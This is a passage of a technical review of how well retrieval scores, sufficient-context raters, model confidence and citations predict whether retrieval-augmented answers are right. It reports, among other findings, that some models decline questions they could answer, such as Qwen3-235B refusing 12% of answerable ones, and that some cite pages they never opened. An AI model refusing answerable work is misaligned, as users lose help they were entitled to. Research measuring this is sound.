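| Answer correct, logical reasoning | 0.51 (0.43–0.57) | 0.57 (0.54–0.60) |

The top score predicts whether retrieval succeeds fairly well on the easiest questions, but barely better than guessing on the hardest. According to the study, this is because developers train retrievers to match texts with similar meanings, so a document about the right subject but the wrong year gets a high score even though it doesn't meet one of the question's conditions.

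The measures of spread performed similarly. Replacing the top score with any of them improved AUROC by roughly five to ten times the difference between the measures. One exception is BM25, a classic keyword search, for which the top score did as well as the gap on the easiest questions (0.701 against 0.695).

The confidence formula of the Egyptian bank's assistant gives 15% of its core weight to agreement among scores. If that means that similar scores raise confidence, the formula gives higher confidence to flat lists like the one for question B, and in these results flat lists tended to accompany failed searches. The bank's rank-based merging also hides how far the first passage scored above the others.

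### The same scores and the correctness of answers

For the last row of the table, Qwen3.6-27B answered 1,384 logical questions with each retriever, using the first five documents. GPT-4o then judged each answer against the documents that the dataset lists as evidence. (The study's text speaks of 11 retrievers here, but its detailed results list 14, and the total of 19,376 answers fits 14.)

Overall, 63.5% of the answers were right. Accuracy was 65.8% among the tenth of answers with the highest top scores and 74.1% among the tenth with the largest gaps. Among the top half by each measure, it was 64.5% and 68.8%. A High label based on the top score would have given users almost no information about whether these answers were right. A label based on the gap would have helped, but even if it covered only one answer in ten, about a quarter of the labeled answers would have been wrong.

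The top score ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not with three retrievers, Qwen2 (AUROC 0.429), Nomic (0.481) and Contriever (0.488). For Nomic and Contriever the difference from 0.5 could be due to chance, but Qwen2's 95% interval runs from 0.398 to 0.459. Qwen2 is the retriever behind the 39.1% accuracy mentioned in the first section. When the study selected a tenth of the same system's answers by gap instead of by top score, 76.8% were right. With the RaDeR retriever, however, 72.5% of the answers selected by top score were right, compared with 66.7% of those selected by gap. Each of these tenths contains about 138 answers, so the accuracy figure for a single retriever is uncertain by seven or eight percentage points in either direction.

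One possible cause of the reversal is that the AUROC for answers pools questions from 12 datasets covering different subjects. If a retriever gives high scores in a field where the language model does badly, the top score can rank answers backwards overall even if it ranks them well within each field. A company whose documents cover several fields could have the same problem.

Overall accuracy varied only slightly with the choice of retriever, from 59.9% to 65.8%. Perhaps the model could often answer correctly regardless of which documents it received, in which case even a perfect forecast of retrieval quality would be of little use in predicting whether an answer was correct. The experiment used one answering model, one automated judge and only the hardest type of question, so it doesn't show how well the top score predicts whether answers to simple factual questions are correct.

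### A predictor trained on the shape of the scores

A designer can also train a predictor on many features of the score list. Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, did this for the Czech nuclear regulator, whose documents are too sensitive to send to outside AI services. Of their predictor's 24 features, 15 describe the shape of the list, such as its gaps and how fast the scores fall, and four describe the general level of similarity. The other five describe the question's text, including its length and whether it contains numbers. The predictor doesn't use the text of the retrieved pages.

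The main test used 14,514 questions about scanned pages in eight domains, including physics, finance and pharmaceuticals. Veselý and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each domain on 80% of its questions and tested it on the rest. Each predicted whether retrieval would succeed, meaning that at least one of the first ten pages retrieved was enough by itself to answer the question.

| Signal | AUROC for retrieval success |
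|---|---|
| Top score | 0.593 |
| Qwen3.5 model that reads the pages | 0.649 |
| Trained predictor, domain not seen in training | 0.706 |
| Trained predictor, same domain as in training | 0.856 |
| Trained predictor combined with the page-reading model, same domain | 0.863 |

The predictor took about 2 milliseconds per question, and the page-reading model took more than 6 seconds. The page-reading model was also overconfident. When the search had failed, its average confidence was 0.77, while the predictor's was 0.37. Adding the page-reading model's judgment to the predictor did not significantly improve results on these domains.

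Performance fell from 0.856 to 0.706 in the stricter test, where Veselý and colleagues trained the predictor on seven domains and tested it on the eighth. The predictor had evidently learned some patterns that held only within a domain. A vendor that sells one system to many customers should expect something closer to the lower figure when it has no graded questions from a customer's own documents. A reduced set of 13 features reached 0.719, but Veselý and colleagues had picked those features for their performance on this same test.

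On the regulator's own documents, the top score was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether the first five pages included a sufficient one (AUROC 0.552). The trained predictor reached 0.893 and the page-reading model 0.832, both much higher than on the other domains. GPT-4o wrote all 1,510 questions, 500 of them on topics that the documents don't cover. Those 500 questions produce characteristically flat score lists, and the predictor separated them from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.934. Among the answerable questions alone, its AUROC for retrieval success was only 0.764. People's real questions may be harder to sort because they can concern topics that the documents only partly cover.

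No language model wrote any answers in these tests, so 0.856 is not a measure of how well the scores identify right answers. We can estimate what it might be worth for that purpose. Let $A_{\text{search}}$ be a signal's AUROC for retrieval success and $A_{\text{answer}}$ its AUROC for correctness. If the signal gives no further information about correctness once we know whether the search succeeded, then

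$$A_{\text{answer}} = 0.5 + (A_{\text{search}} - 0.5) \times [P(\text{success} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{wrong})]$$

The bracketed term is the share of right answers that followed a successful search minus the same share for wrong answers. In the previous section's invented system, with current documents, those shares are 74% and 29% if we count sufficient context as success. An AUROC of 0.856 for retrieval would then become 0.66 for correctness, and 0.706 would become 0.59.

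### Predicting the quality of the answer

*Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* measured answer quality directly, using 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered the questions. The study then compared each signal with the answers' F1 scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

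The top retrieval score correlated weakly with answer quality, at 0.16, 0.22 or 0.23 depending on the search method. A weighted combination of five retrieval signals raised the correlation to 0.25–0.30. The probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer did about as well alone (0.26–0.30). Combining all of these signals with measures of the documents' readability raised the correlation to 0.37–0.40, so the retrieval signals and the model's probabilities evidently carry partly different information. In tests with one of the search methods, the retrieval signals became less accurate as the number of documents rose from two to ten, while the model's probabilities became more accurate.

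The study also found evidence against the advice to replace the top score with a measure of spread. NQC, a normalized standard deviation, predicted answer quality less well than the top score with all three search methods, and with one of them its correlation with answer quality was negative (−0.13). The study did not test the gap itself, and its questions were simpler than the logical ones in *The Magnitude Mirage*. Still, a designer can't assume that a measure of spread will predict answer quality better than the top score for every collection and retriever.

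One of its examples shows how a relevant document can lead to a wrong answer. Asked who won the most NBA MVP (most valuable player) awards, the model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar when it had no documents. It no longer gave the correct answer when it was given a relevant passage that said the player had won the award a record six times but left out his name.

*Predicting RAG Performance for Text Completion* (Huly, Carmel and Kurland, 2025) examines a third prediction target, how much retrieval improves the output of systems that continue a text. It measures the improvement in perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the words that actually follow, not whether it answers a question correctly. Predictors trained for this task clearly outperformed older ones designed for document search, according to the Technion's summary of a talk on the work.

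*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* applied the idea to question answering, using 3,600 test questions from each of three datasets. Predictors based on the distribution of retrieval scores mostly had correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with the improvement in the answer from retrieval. A trained model that used the question and the passages reached up to 0.50. The best predictor, which also used the answers generated with and without retrieval, reached up to 0.89. These correlations don't measure how well the predictors track correctness, because retrieval brings no improvement when the model would already answer correctly without it.

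Veselý and colleagues tested the score features from this earlier work on their own eight domains, again with retrieval success as the target. Six features from Huly and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.714, and four from the study of answer quality reached 0.643, both higher than the top score alone.

### Whether to read more passages

Retrieval scores may also help a system decide how many passages to read. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) tested a model that could answer with no passages, one passage or five, in seven settings of about 2,000 questions each. In three settings, the passages came from a small pool attached to each question, and the pool usually contained the answer. In the other four, they came from a search of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages.

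Each signal for the step from one passage to five was tested on the questions where the extra passages changed the outcome. The test measured how well the signal separated answers that became right from those that became wrong. In two of the settings with small pools, the similarity scores had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61, while the model's confidence in the answer it had given without any documents had AUROCs of only 0.50 and 0.44. The similarity scores showed no such effect in the third pool setting or on Wikipedia.

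The model's confidence was more useful for deciding whether to retrieve at all. Confidence separated the questions that a first passage helped from those it harmed with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.74. When the system could read an average of only half a passage per question, giving passages to the questions on which the model was least confident raised accuracy by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points over the best policy that ignored the question. But the model must first attempt every question without documents, which takes time. When Dong and colleagues compared policies that took equally long, the advantage remained in only three of the seven settings, all three on Wikipedia.

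How much retrieval helped also depended on the collection. On a set of trivia questions, five passages from the small pools raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 54.1% to 84.1% and turned only 3.7% of the answers from right to wrong. On the same questions, five passages from Wikipedia corrected 14.7% of the answers and turned 13.2% from right to wrong. The larger Qwen3-32B answered 68.2% of the questions correctly with no documents and 61.6% with five Wikipedia passages. A label that rose whenever the search returned something would have marked the larger model's answers as better supported, although the passages had made them less accurate on average.

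## Experiments on coverage, compared with the model's own confidence

Coverage should predict correctness better than a retrieval score does, because it concerns what the retrieved text contains and not only how closely the text matches the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sufficient Context*. They grouped questions by whether the retrieved text had enough information to answer them, then counted the correct answers in each group.

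### A definition that leaves out the right answer

Write $Q$ for the question and $C$ for the retrieved text. Joren and colleagues define sufficient context as follows:

$$(Q, C) \text{ is sufficient} \iff \text{some } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given the information in } C$$

"Plausible" means that $A'$ is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The definition doesn't require $A'$ to be correct, so the outdated bank page from the first section counts as sufficient context. Joren and colleagues left out correctness deliberately, because a system in use doesn't know the right answer and couldn't apply a test that required it. The definition is also unaffected by the mistakes in benchmarks' reference answers.

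The definition is otherwise strict. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. A model may combine facts from several passages, but the text has to supply every link.

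*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaces the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and treats declining to answer as the correct response. The altered passage is still sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so a label based on coverage would be High. A yes-or-no judgment of sufficiency is also too coarse for questions that the documents cover only in part, which *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies. A model should answer one part of such a question and decline another.

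### Automatic raters

To label thousands of cases, Joren and colleagues needed a model that could apply the definition. They first labeled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand, and made the set difficult by including text closely related to the question but insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human labels in 93.0% of cases (95% interval about 87% to 96%). FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper rater, reached 87.8%. Checking whether the reference answer appears in the text reached 80.9%, but that requires knowing the answer.

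A rater can also score well without judging the evidence. *SURE-RAG* first built a test from scientific claims by removing or replacing the evidence for them. A classifier that looked only at text length scored 21% higher on it than the paper's own method, because the editing had left traces. The paper treats that test as a warning and uses another built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. There, the paper's method had an average score of 0.91 across its three categories (supported, refuted and insufficient), compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o. The method judges all the passages together, since a missing link between two facts doesn't show up when a system scores each passage separately.

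### Right answers without sufficient context

Joren and colleagues used 452 questions from FreshQA, which asks about facts that change, and 500 each from HotpotQA and Musique, which require combining facts. Each question came with up to 6,000 tokens of text. Even in Musique, which supplies its own passages, the rater found 55.4% of the contexts insufficient. The models, all from 2024, included Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 2 27B. A language model marked each response as right, wrong or a refusal.

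The models generally did better with sufficient context, but the leading ones still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly without it. These percentages include refusals in the total, so accuracy among the questions the models answered was at least as high. A label based on sufficiency alone would have marked all the answers given without sufficient context Low.

Joren and colleagues list eight explanations for these answers. Two involve lucky guesses, on a yes-or-no question or a choice between two bands. In two others, the text supplies part of a chain of facts and the model infers or remembers the rest. In one example, the text lists the actresses in a television series but not their roles. The model may also work through more steps than the rater thought feasible, or guess what an ambiguous question means. The rater or the grader may have made a mistake. The last explanation is that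 the model already knew the answer, which Joren and colleagues believe accounts for most cases. It doesn't account for all of them, because models got some questions wrong with no text but right with insufficient text.

A "low" label fairly describes a lucky guess, even a correct one, but not an answer for which the text supplied one half and the model could reliably supply the other. Sufficiency can't distinguish between these cases, but the model's own confidence might.

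The models also made errors when the context was sufficient, and they were usually more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. In some of these cases the source contradicted the reference answer, which the definition of sufficient context allows. In others the model failed to combine the facts or do the arithmetic. Joren and colleagues often could not identify the cause.

Retrieved text also made the models answer more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of declining fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

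### Tests of newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use different questions and definitions, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 35% to 62%, but they show which parts of the pattern depend on the model.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) comes close to measuring guessing alone. Some of its questions concern pages that appeared after GPT-OSS 120B's training data ended. Without any documents, that model scored 19.8% on these questions and GPT-4.1 scored 15.5%, which the study attributes to correct guesses from older, general knowledge. All the other models scored lower. If models can guess the answers to at most a fifth of such questions, most of the correct answers behind the much higher rates in Joren and colleagues' experiment probably did come from knowledge, though their questions may also have been easier to guess.

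In at least one setting, retrieval made models refuse more often rather than less. In *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, Qwen3.6 declined 22.6% of questions without documents and 74.9% when given five retrieved abstracts. For Qwen3.8, the rate rose from 4.0% to 49.8%. When the abstracts lacked a value, the models treated it as unavailable, and both scored worse than they had with no documents.

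The model's confidence also seems to depend on how closely the text resembles an answer. In *I Don't Know* (2026), a system based on a GPT model answered 22 of 30 questions confidently when given relevant text and 19 of 30 when given incomplete text. When the text was irrelevant, this system and three more cautious versions of it expressed uncertainty in 114 of 120 responses. A coverage label would most need to flag the incomplete texts.

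*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that many newer models give plausible answers without evidence, while others decline to answer although they have enough. Even Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, declined 12% of the questions it had enough information to answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested four models on legal questions. They correctly refused in 81.9% of the cases where the text did not contain the answer, but when the text did contain the answer, only 61.0% of their responses were correct, complete and fully supported.

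### Restoring and deleting passages

Answers are better with sufficient context, but the context may not be the cause. Well-documented subjects may be easier, and the model may be able to answer questions about them without the context. In *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) separated the effect of the context from that of the subject by changing the passages and keeping the questions the same.

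Liao and colleagues used three datasets in which annotators had marked the passages needed for each answer. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained for the task, answered 1,000 questions from each dataset using the five highest-ranked passages. If a needed passage was missing, they substituted it for an irrelevant one, and if none was missing, they replaced one of the needed passages. They kept the model and the number of passages the same. The scores below are F1.

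| Dataset | Questions with all needed passages in the top five | F1 with a needed passage missing | F1 after restoring it | F1 lost by deleting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 94.8% | 0.390 | 0.804 | 0.269 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.7% | 0.505 | 0.792 | 0.406 |
| MuSiQue | 31.3% | 0.326 | 0.610 | 0.337 |

The effects are large in both directions, and repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. In a related test, removing irrelevant passages changed F1 by at most 0.063, so the loss does not come from shortening the text. Coverage therefore improves answers to questions that depend on several facts.

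How a label measures coverage also matters. On MuSiQue, the top five passages included an average of 65.1% of the needed passages, but all of them for only 31.3% of questions. A label that reported the share of information found would be fairly high for many questions that lacked the decisive fact.

Full coverage doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When Liao and colleagues trained a separate model for each arrangement of passages, moving the needed passages to the front, without adding any, raised F1 by 0.026 to 0.070. A coverage label would be the same for either arrangement, but a model asked for the lead character of the sitcom *Get Smart* answered "Agent 99" when irrelevant passages separated the two it needed, and "Maxwell Smart" when those two came first.

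### Three signals in AB-RAG

*AB-RAG* tested how well source signals and model confidence predict whether the same system's answers are correct. The first signal is the model's certainty, measured from token probabilities or, where those are unavailable, from agreement among three sampled answers. The second is the similarity between the answer and evidence vectors, a rough measure of whether the evidence supports the answer. The third is the variance of the reranker's scores. The system adds the three signals with weights of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, respectively. The table shows the AUROC for each signal and for the weighted sum, with 200 questions per row.

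| Model and questions | Model's certainty | Answer–evidence similarity | Spread of scores | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, HotpotQA | 0.607 | 0.517 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HotpotQA | 0.651 | 0.568 | 0.550 | 0.644 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.769 | 0.353 | 0.572 | 0.682 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.776 | 0.374 | 0.594 | 0.733 |

The model's certainty is the best signal in every row, and it is more informative for the stronger model. Answer–evidence similarity is close to chance for the two small models and well below it for Claude Haiku. *AB-RAG* attributes this to the mismatch between a two-word answer and a hundred-word passage. The grading may also have contributed, because an answer had to match the reference exactly, so "Wichita, Kansas" counted as wrong where the reference was "Wichita". If wordier answers tend to resemble the evidence more, this rule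 would make the similarity signal look worse than it is.

The spread of scores is weakly useful at best. With 200 questions and about a third of the answers right, an AUROC of 0.57 is uncertain by roughly 0.08 in either direction. *AB-RAG* originally subtracted the spread, on the assumption that scattered scores meant an unsure search, and reversed the sign after measuring an AUROC of 0.427. Reversing any signal that ranks below chance puts it above chance on the same data, so the corrected sign needs a test on new questions. (The larger study in *The Magnitude Mirage* does point the same way: the score gap did at least as well as the top score with all 14 retrievers.)

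In all four rows, the weighted sum ranks answers less well than the model's certainty alone. The comparison is rough because the system retrieves in several rounds and the figures may come from different rounds, but it shows no sign that the source signals helped. They could hardly have helped at the system's threshold of 0.6, because under the published formula the two signals together add at most about 0.11. When only two of three sampled answers agree, certainty contributes 0.47, so the total cannot reach 0.6. For the two models that rely on sampling, a High or Low label cut at that threshold would therefore depend only on whether all three answers agreed. The threshold was still informative on TriviaQA, where 57.6% of the 139 answers above it matched the reference and none of the 61 below it did.

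### Passage utility

Sources may still carry information about correctness, even though two simple source signals failed. *MAM-AI* (2026), about a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, comes close to concluding that they don't. It finds that no cut-off on the assistant's retrieval scores could separate good passages from bad ones, and infers that a usable signal would have to come from the answering model. But a retrieval score is only one way of assessing a passage.

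Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small model to predict how useful a passage would be to a particular answering model. They gave the answering model one passage at a time and recorded whether its answer was correct ($a$, either 0 or 1) and how strongly the passage supported that answer ($e$, from 0 to 1). The passage's utility is

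$$v = \frac{a + e}{2}$$

The small model learns to predict $v$ from the question and the passage alone. For a new question with five passages, the highest of the five predicted utilities becomes the confidence in the answer. This signal is therefore available, like the provenance labels in the first section, before the answering model writes anything.

The experiments compared passage utility with several measures of model confidence, using three answering models and six datasets. The strongest of these measures, p(true), shows the model its own sampled answers and 20 worked examples, then measures the probability the model gives to "true". Passage utility had the higher AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, averaging 0.79 against 0.74. Its advantage was greatest on questions about things that don't exist, where it scored 0.80 to 0.82 and p(true) scored 0.62 to 0.68. On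 such questions, a model can invent an answer and then give it a high probability of being true. On trivia, which a model can often answer without help, p(true) did better with Llama 3.1 8B (0.88 against 0.78).

A signal based only on the question and the sources can match or beat the model's own confidence. Unlike an ordinary provenance label, this signal comes from a predictor trained on answers marked right or wrong. When Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata ranked the training passages by support alone, leaving correctness out of that part of the training, average AUROC fell from about 0.80 to 0.72. However, they trained a new predictor for every answering model and every dataset, and the results do not show how a predictor trained on one collection performs on another.

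### Where model confidence fails

A weakness of model confidence in RAG is that the same score can mean different things depending on what the search found. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, examined perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to every word of an answer. They had models insert a false or unsupported detail into answers that otherwise followed the retrieved text. Perplexity distinguished these from faithful answers of similar length with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91.

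They then let the systems retrieve only one passage and examined naturally occurring errors. In the two worst combinations of model and dataset, AUROC fell to 0.285 and 0.200, meaning that unsupported answers tended to look more certain than supported ones. The second figure rests on only seven supported answers, but its entire interval is below 0.5. With two passages, AUROC recovered to about 0.75 in both combinations. Ansari and Agrahari attribute the reversal to the model's ability to answer fluently from memory when the passage lacks the fact. Low perplexity then reflects the model's memory rather than the source. Such an answer may still be true, so the reversal applies to support and not necessarily to correctness.

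Confidence can also fail in the fields where people most need help from documents. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 32B on medical questions, first without documents and then with them. On US licensing questions, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 74.6%, and the model's confidence in its first answer had an AUROC of 0.781. On specialist questions, accuracy rose from 14.8% to 26.0%, but the AUROC was 0.506. Recalibrating the confidence did not help, because recalibration can't create a ranking that the original scores lack.

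She and colleagues repeated the test on five newer and much larger models, using confidence expressed in words. On the specialist questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.408 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.614 for Qwen3.7-Plus, although Qwen3.7-Plus had reached 0.869 on the licensing questions. These figures show that a model's confidence before retrieval may not indicate when it needs documents. They do not show whether the model can judge an answer it has written from those documents.

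Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, measured uncertainty after retrieval by counting how many options in a multiple-choice question a system could not rule out. Across eight RAG methods, the more accurate ones generally left fewer options open. But on health questions that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong without retrieval, adding retrieval raised accuracy without changing the model's uncertainty.

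A confidence score can also rank answers fairly well without being useful in practice. In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.81 for the confidence of small models answering from memory. They tested a policy that used this confidence to choose between memory and retrieval, and it did worse than always retrieving. The questions had been generated from the documents being searched, and retrieval alone achieved 92% to 99.8% of the accuracy that a perfect choice between the two could have reached.

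### Combining the two

Source signals and model confidence can add to each other, but the gains are uneven and depend on how a designer combines them. Joren and colleagues provide the clearest positive result. They fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{1 - P(\text{wrong})} = \alpha - \beta s - \gamma m$$

Here $s$ is 1 if a rater finds the context sufficient and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the model's own probability that its answer is right. The data determine $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. If $\beta$ were 1 and $\gamma$ were 4, sufficient context would count the same as 25 percentage points of model confidence, so an answer with 60% confidence and sufficient context would rank above one with 80% confidence and insufficient context. The system withholds the answers with the highest estimated risk.

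Combining the label with model confidence raised selective accuracy over confidence alone by more than ten percentage points for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA when the system answered only the safest questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same dataset, the gain was more than five points when it answered about 70% of questions. The gain was smaller for other pairs of model and dataset. For Gemma on Musique, the fitted $\beta$ was zero, so the label added nothing there.

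Joren and colleagues attribute the zero to Gemma's low overall accuracy on Musique (18.4%). When most answers are wrong, the model's confidence already identifies most of the errors. The rater may also have contributed. For this experiment they used the cheaper FLAMe, which reads the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole text sufficient if any piece is. Musique's questions need facts from several passages, so the rater can miss that the text is sufficient when those passages fall into different pieces.

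The study of answer quality described in the previous section also found a gain from combining both kinds of signal with measures of readability. *AB-RAG* found no gain with weights set by hand. This contrast suggests fitting the weights to graded answers, so that a weak or reversed signal can receive a weight near zero, as happened with Gemma.

Some gains are also smaller than they first appear. Ansari and Agrahari combined three measures of token probability with the distance between the answer's vector and the text's. On 875 answers that people had checked for support, the AUROC rose from 0.584 for perplexity alone to 0.643 for the combination. But average token probability, another of the three measures, reached 0.632 by itself, while the distance reached only 0.519. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a different measure of the model's confidence. The combination did improve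 calibration on their constructed examples, where the average gap between stated risk and observed frequency fell from 0.072 to 0.035.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, use the source to correct the model's confidence instead of adding a separate score. They set out five conditions for how uncertainty should change once a model has seen a document. For example, if a model names Old Trafford as Manchester United's stadium both before and after reading a passage that supports that answer, its uncertainty should fall. If it names Wembley both times and the passage contradicts that answer, its uncertainty should rise. If its answer stays the same after an irrelevant passage, its uncertainty should not change. The existing measures they tested satisfied only two of the five conditions and mostly violated the others. Adjusting the measures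 according to whether the text supports or contradicts the answer improved their AUROC.

All five conditions assume that the retrieved text is true and doesn't contradict itself. If the page were outdated, the same correction would lower the confidence of a model that answered with the current fee from memory, because the page disagreed, and raise the confidence of one that copied the old fee.

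## Studies of citations and answer errors

People who read a RAG answer see its citations but seldom see its retrieval scores or the model's token probabilities. A label can use whether the answer cites anything, how many citations it has, whether the cited text supports the claim, and whether the model drew its answer from that text. Researchers have measured all four, mostly as desirable qualities in themselves, but few have tested whether they predict errors.

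### Whether the answer cites anything

The presence of a citation is easy to check, and some confidence scores use it. Inventive AI's score, for example, drops when sentences lack references. But commercial research assistants now almost always cite something, so the presence of a citation can't separate many right answers from wrong ones. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents in *Cited but Not Verified*. The 11 commercial models produced a report with valid citations for 83% to 100% of the queries.

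When some answers include citations and others don't, the type of question may be the reason. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), yes-or-no questions had the lowest citation rates in every dataset because models tended to answer only yes or no. Yet the baseline scored higher on these questions than the two methods that enforced citations, even though it cited less often. The paper counts a correct answer without a citation as a failure, which is reasonable if the goal is an answer that readers can check, but a confidence label that did the same would mark some correct answers Low.

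Citations can also change while the answers stay the same. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, located the components of Llama 3.1 8B that drive its decision to cite. Strengthening them restored more than 90% of missing citations on simple factual questions, with hardly any effect on whether the answers were right. On 6,808 harder questions from HotpotQA, the unmodified model's answers contained the right answer 55% of the time but cited exactly the required documents in only 0.1% of cases. It managed both four times. (Some citations failed only because of their format.)

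*VeriCite* (2025) produced much better citations than its baselines, with similar accuracy, while *C²-Cite* (2026) reports that directly fine-tuning a model to write citations made its answers less correct on one dataset. These experiments compare ways of citing or types of question, so they don't show how well the presence of a citation predicts correctness. A direct test would compare the accuracy of one system's cited and uncited answers.

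### The number of citations

Onweller and colleagues gave their agents 130 research queries and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether the citation passed a "Fact Check". The commercial models' links worked at least 94% of the time, and the cited pages were on topic at least 80% of the time. Their Fact Check scores ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

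Onweller and colleagues call the third score factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A language model compares the two, and the claim fails if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain, even if the claim is true. A false claim passes if the page contains the same error. A link at the end of a passage counts as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, so a single link at the end of a paragraph must lead to a page that supports the whole paragraph.

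The study found that providers whose models cited more had lower scores. OpenAI's models produced the most citations and scored 39% to 59%, while Anthropic's scored 52% to 77%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model's attention is spread too thinly when it has to combine many passages. They didn't test this explanation, and the comparison can't show that adding citations makes a given answer worse.

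To see why, suppose provider A's answers are right 50% of the time with 10 citations and 60% with 20, while provider B's are right 80% of the time with two citations and 90% with four. Provider A cites more and is right less often, but both providers' answers are right more often when they have more citations. The difference between the providers could come from their models, search tools or training, or from which reports were included. OpenAI's models produced a cited report for every query, and Anthropic's for 83% to 97%. If the missing reports concerned the harder queries, leaving them out would raise Anthropic's scores.

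A second experiment avoids most of these problems by varying how many tool calls (searches and similar steps) each model could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's Fact Check score fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. This is better evidence that longer research leads to weaker support, but the size of the effect is doubtful because GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main comparison, where the commercial models made 73 to 211 calls. The experiment also varied the amount of searching, not the number of citations, and a longer search may lead to more specific claims that are harder to support. It did not measure whether the claims were true.

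Another comparison of systems suggests the opposite. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research assistants in August 2025. Of the six with detailed results, GPT-5's research mode and YouChat averaged the most citations per statement (1.4 and 0.8). They also had the highest share of citations that supported their statements (79.1% and 72.3%). The other four averaged 0.2 to 0.4 citations per statement, and no more than 62.1% of any one system's citations supported its statements. Six systems are too few to establish a trend, but the contrast with Onweller and colleagues' result shows how much such comparisons depend on which systems are included.

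Neither study compares the number of citations with correctness. In a small test, Knafou and colleagues compared the number of verified passages with correctness and found that the count did not usefully rank answers. Until someone repeats that test on a larger scale, there is little reason to raise an answer's confidence label because the answer has more citations.

### When models search but do not read

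Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, compared citation support with answer correctness. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the tested models' training ended, such as athletes' clubs, company revenues, drug label warnings and senior executives. Each fact has an outdated value and a current one, so an answer that repeats the old value is easy to recognize.

In one of their examples, on August 8, 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenAI's own web search whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's CEO. The model searched PayPal's website once, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes and cited an article on paypal.com, but Enrique Lores had become CEO on March 1.

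Walters and colleagues then compared models using fixed search results. For 223 of the facts, Luna and six configurations of open models received the same ten results, each with a title, URL and text snippet. The results always included the page with the current value, and the models could open pages. On direct questions, the models answered 85.8% to 95.4% correctly, not counting refusals.

How much the models read made a difference, as these results for all seven configurations show:

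| What the model did | Outdated answers |
|---|---|
| Answered from snippets without opening a page | 87 of 1,366 (6.4%) |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 17 of 990 (1.7%) |
| Cited a page it had opened | 8 of 632 (1.3%) |

The gap was widest for sports, where the open models gave outdated answers 20.2% of the time when they used snippets alone and 2.1% of the time when they cited an opened page. Systems already record which pages they open, so a designer could build a label from this without collecting new data. If the three rows were labeled Low, Medium and High, in that order, the label would have an AUROC of about 0.67 for distinguishing outdated answers from the rest. A warning on every answer from snippets alone would flag 78% of the outdated answers, but 94% of the flagged answers would not be outdated.

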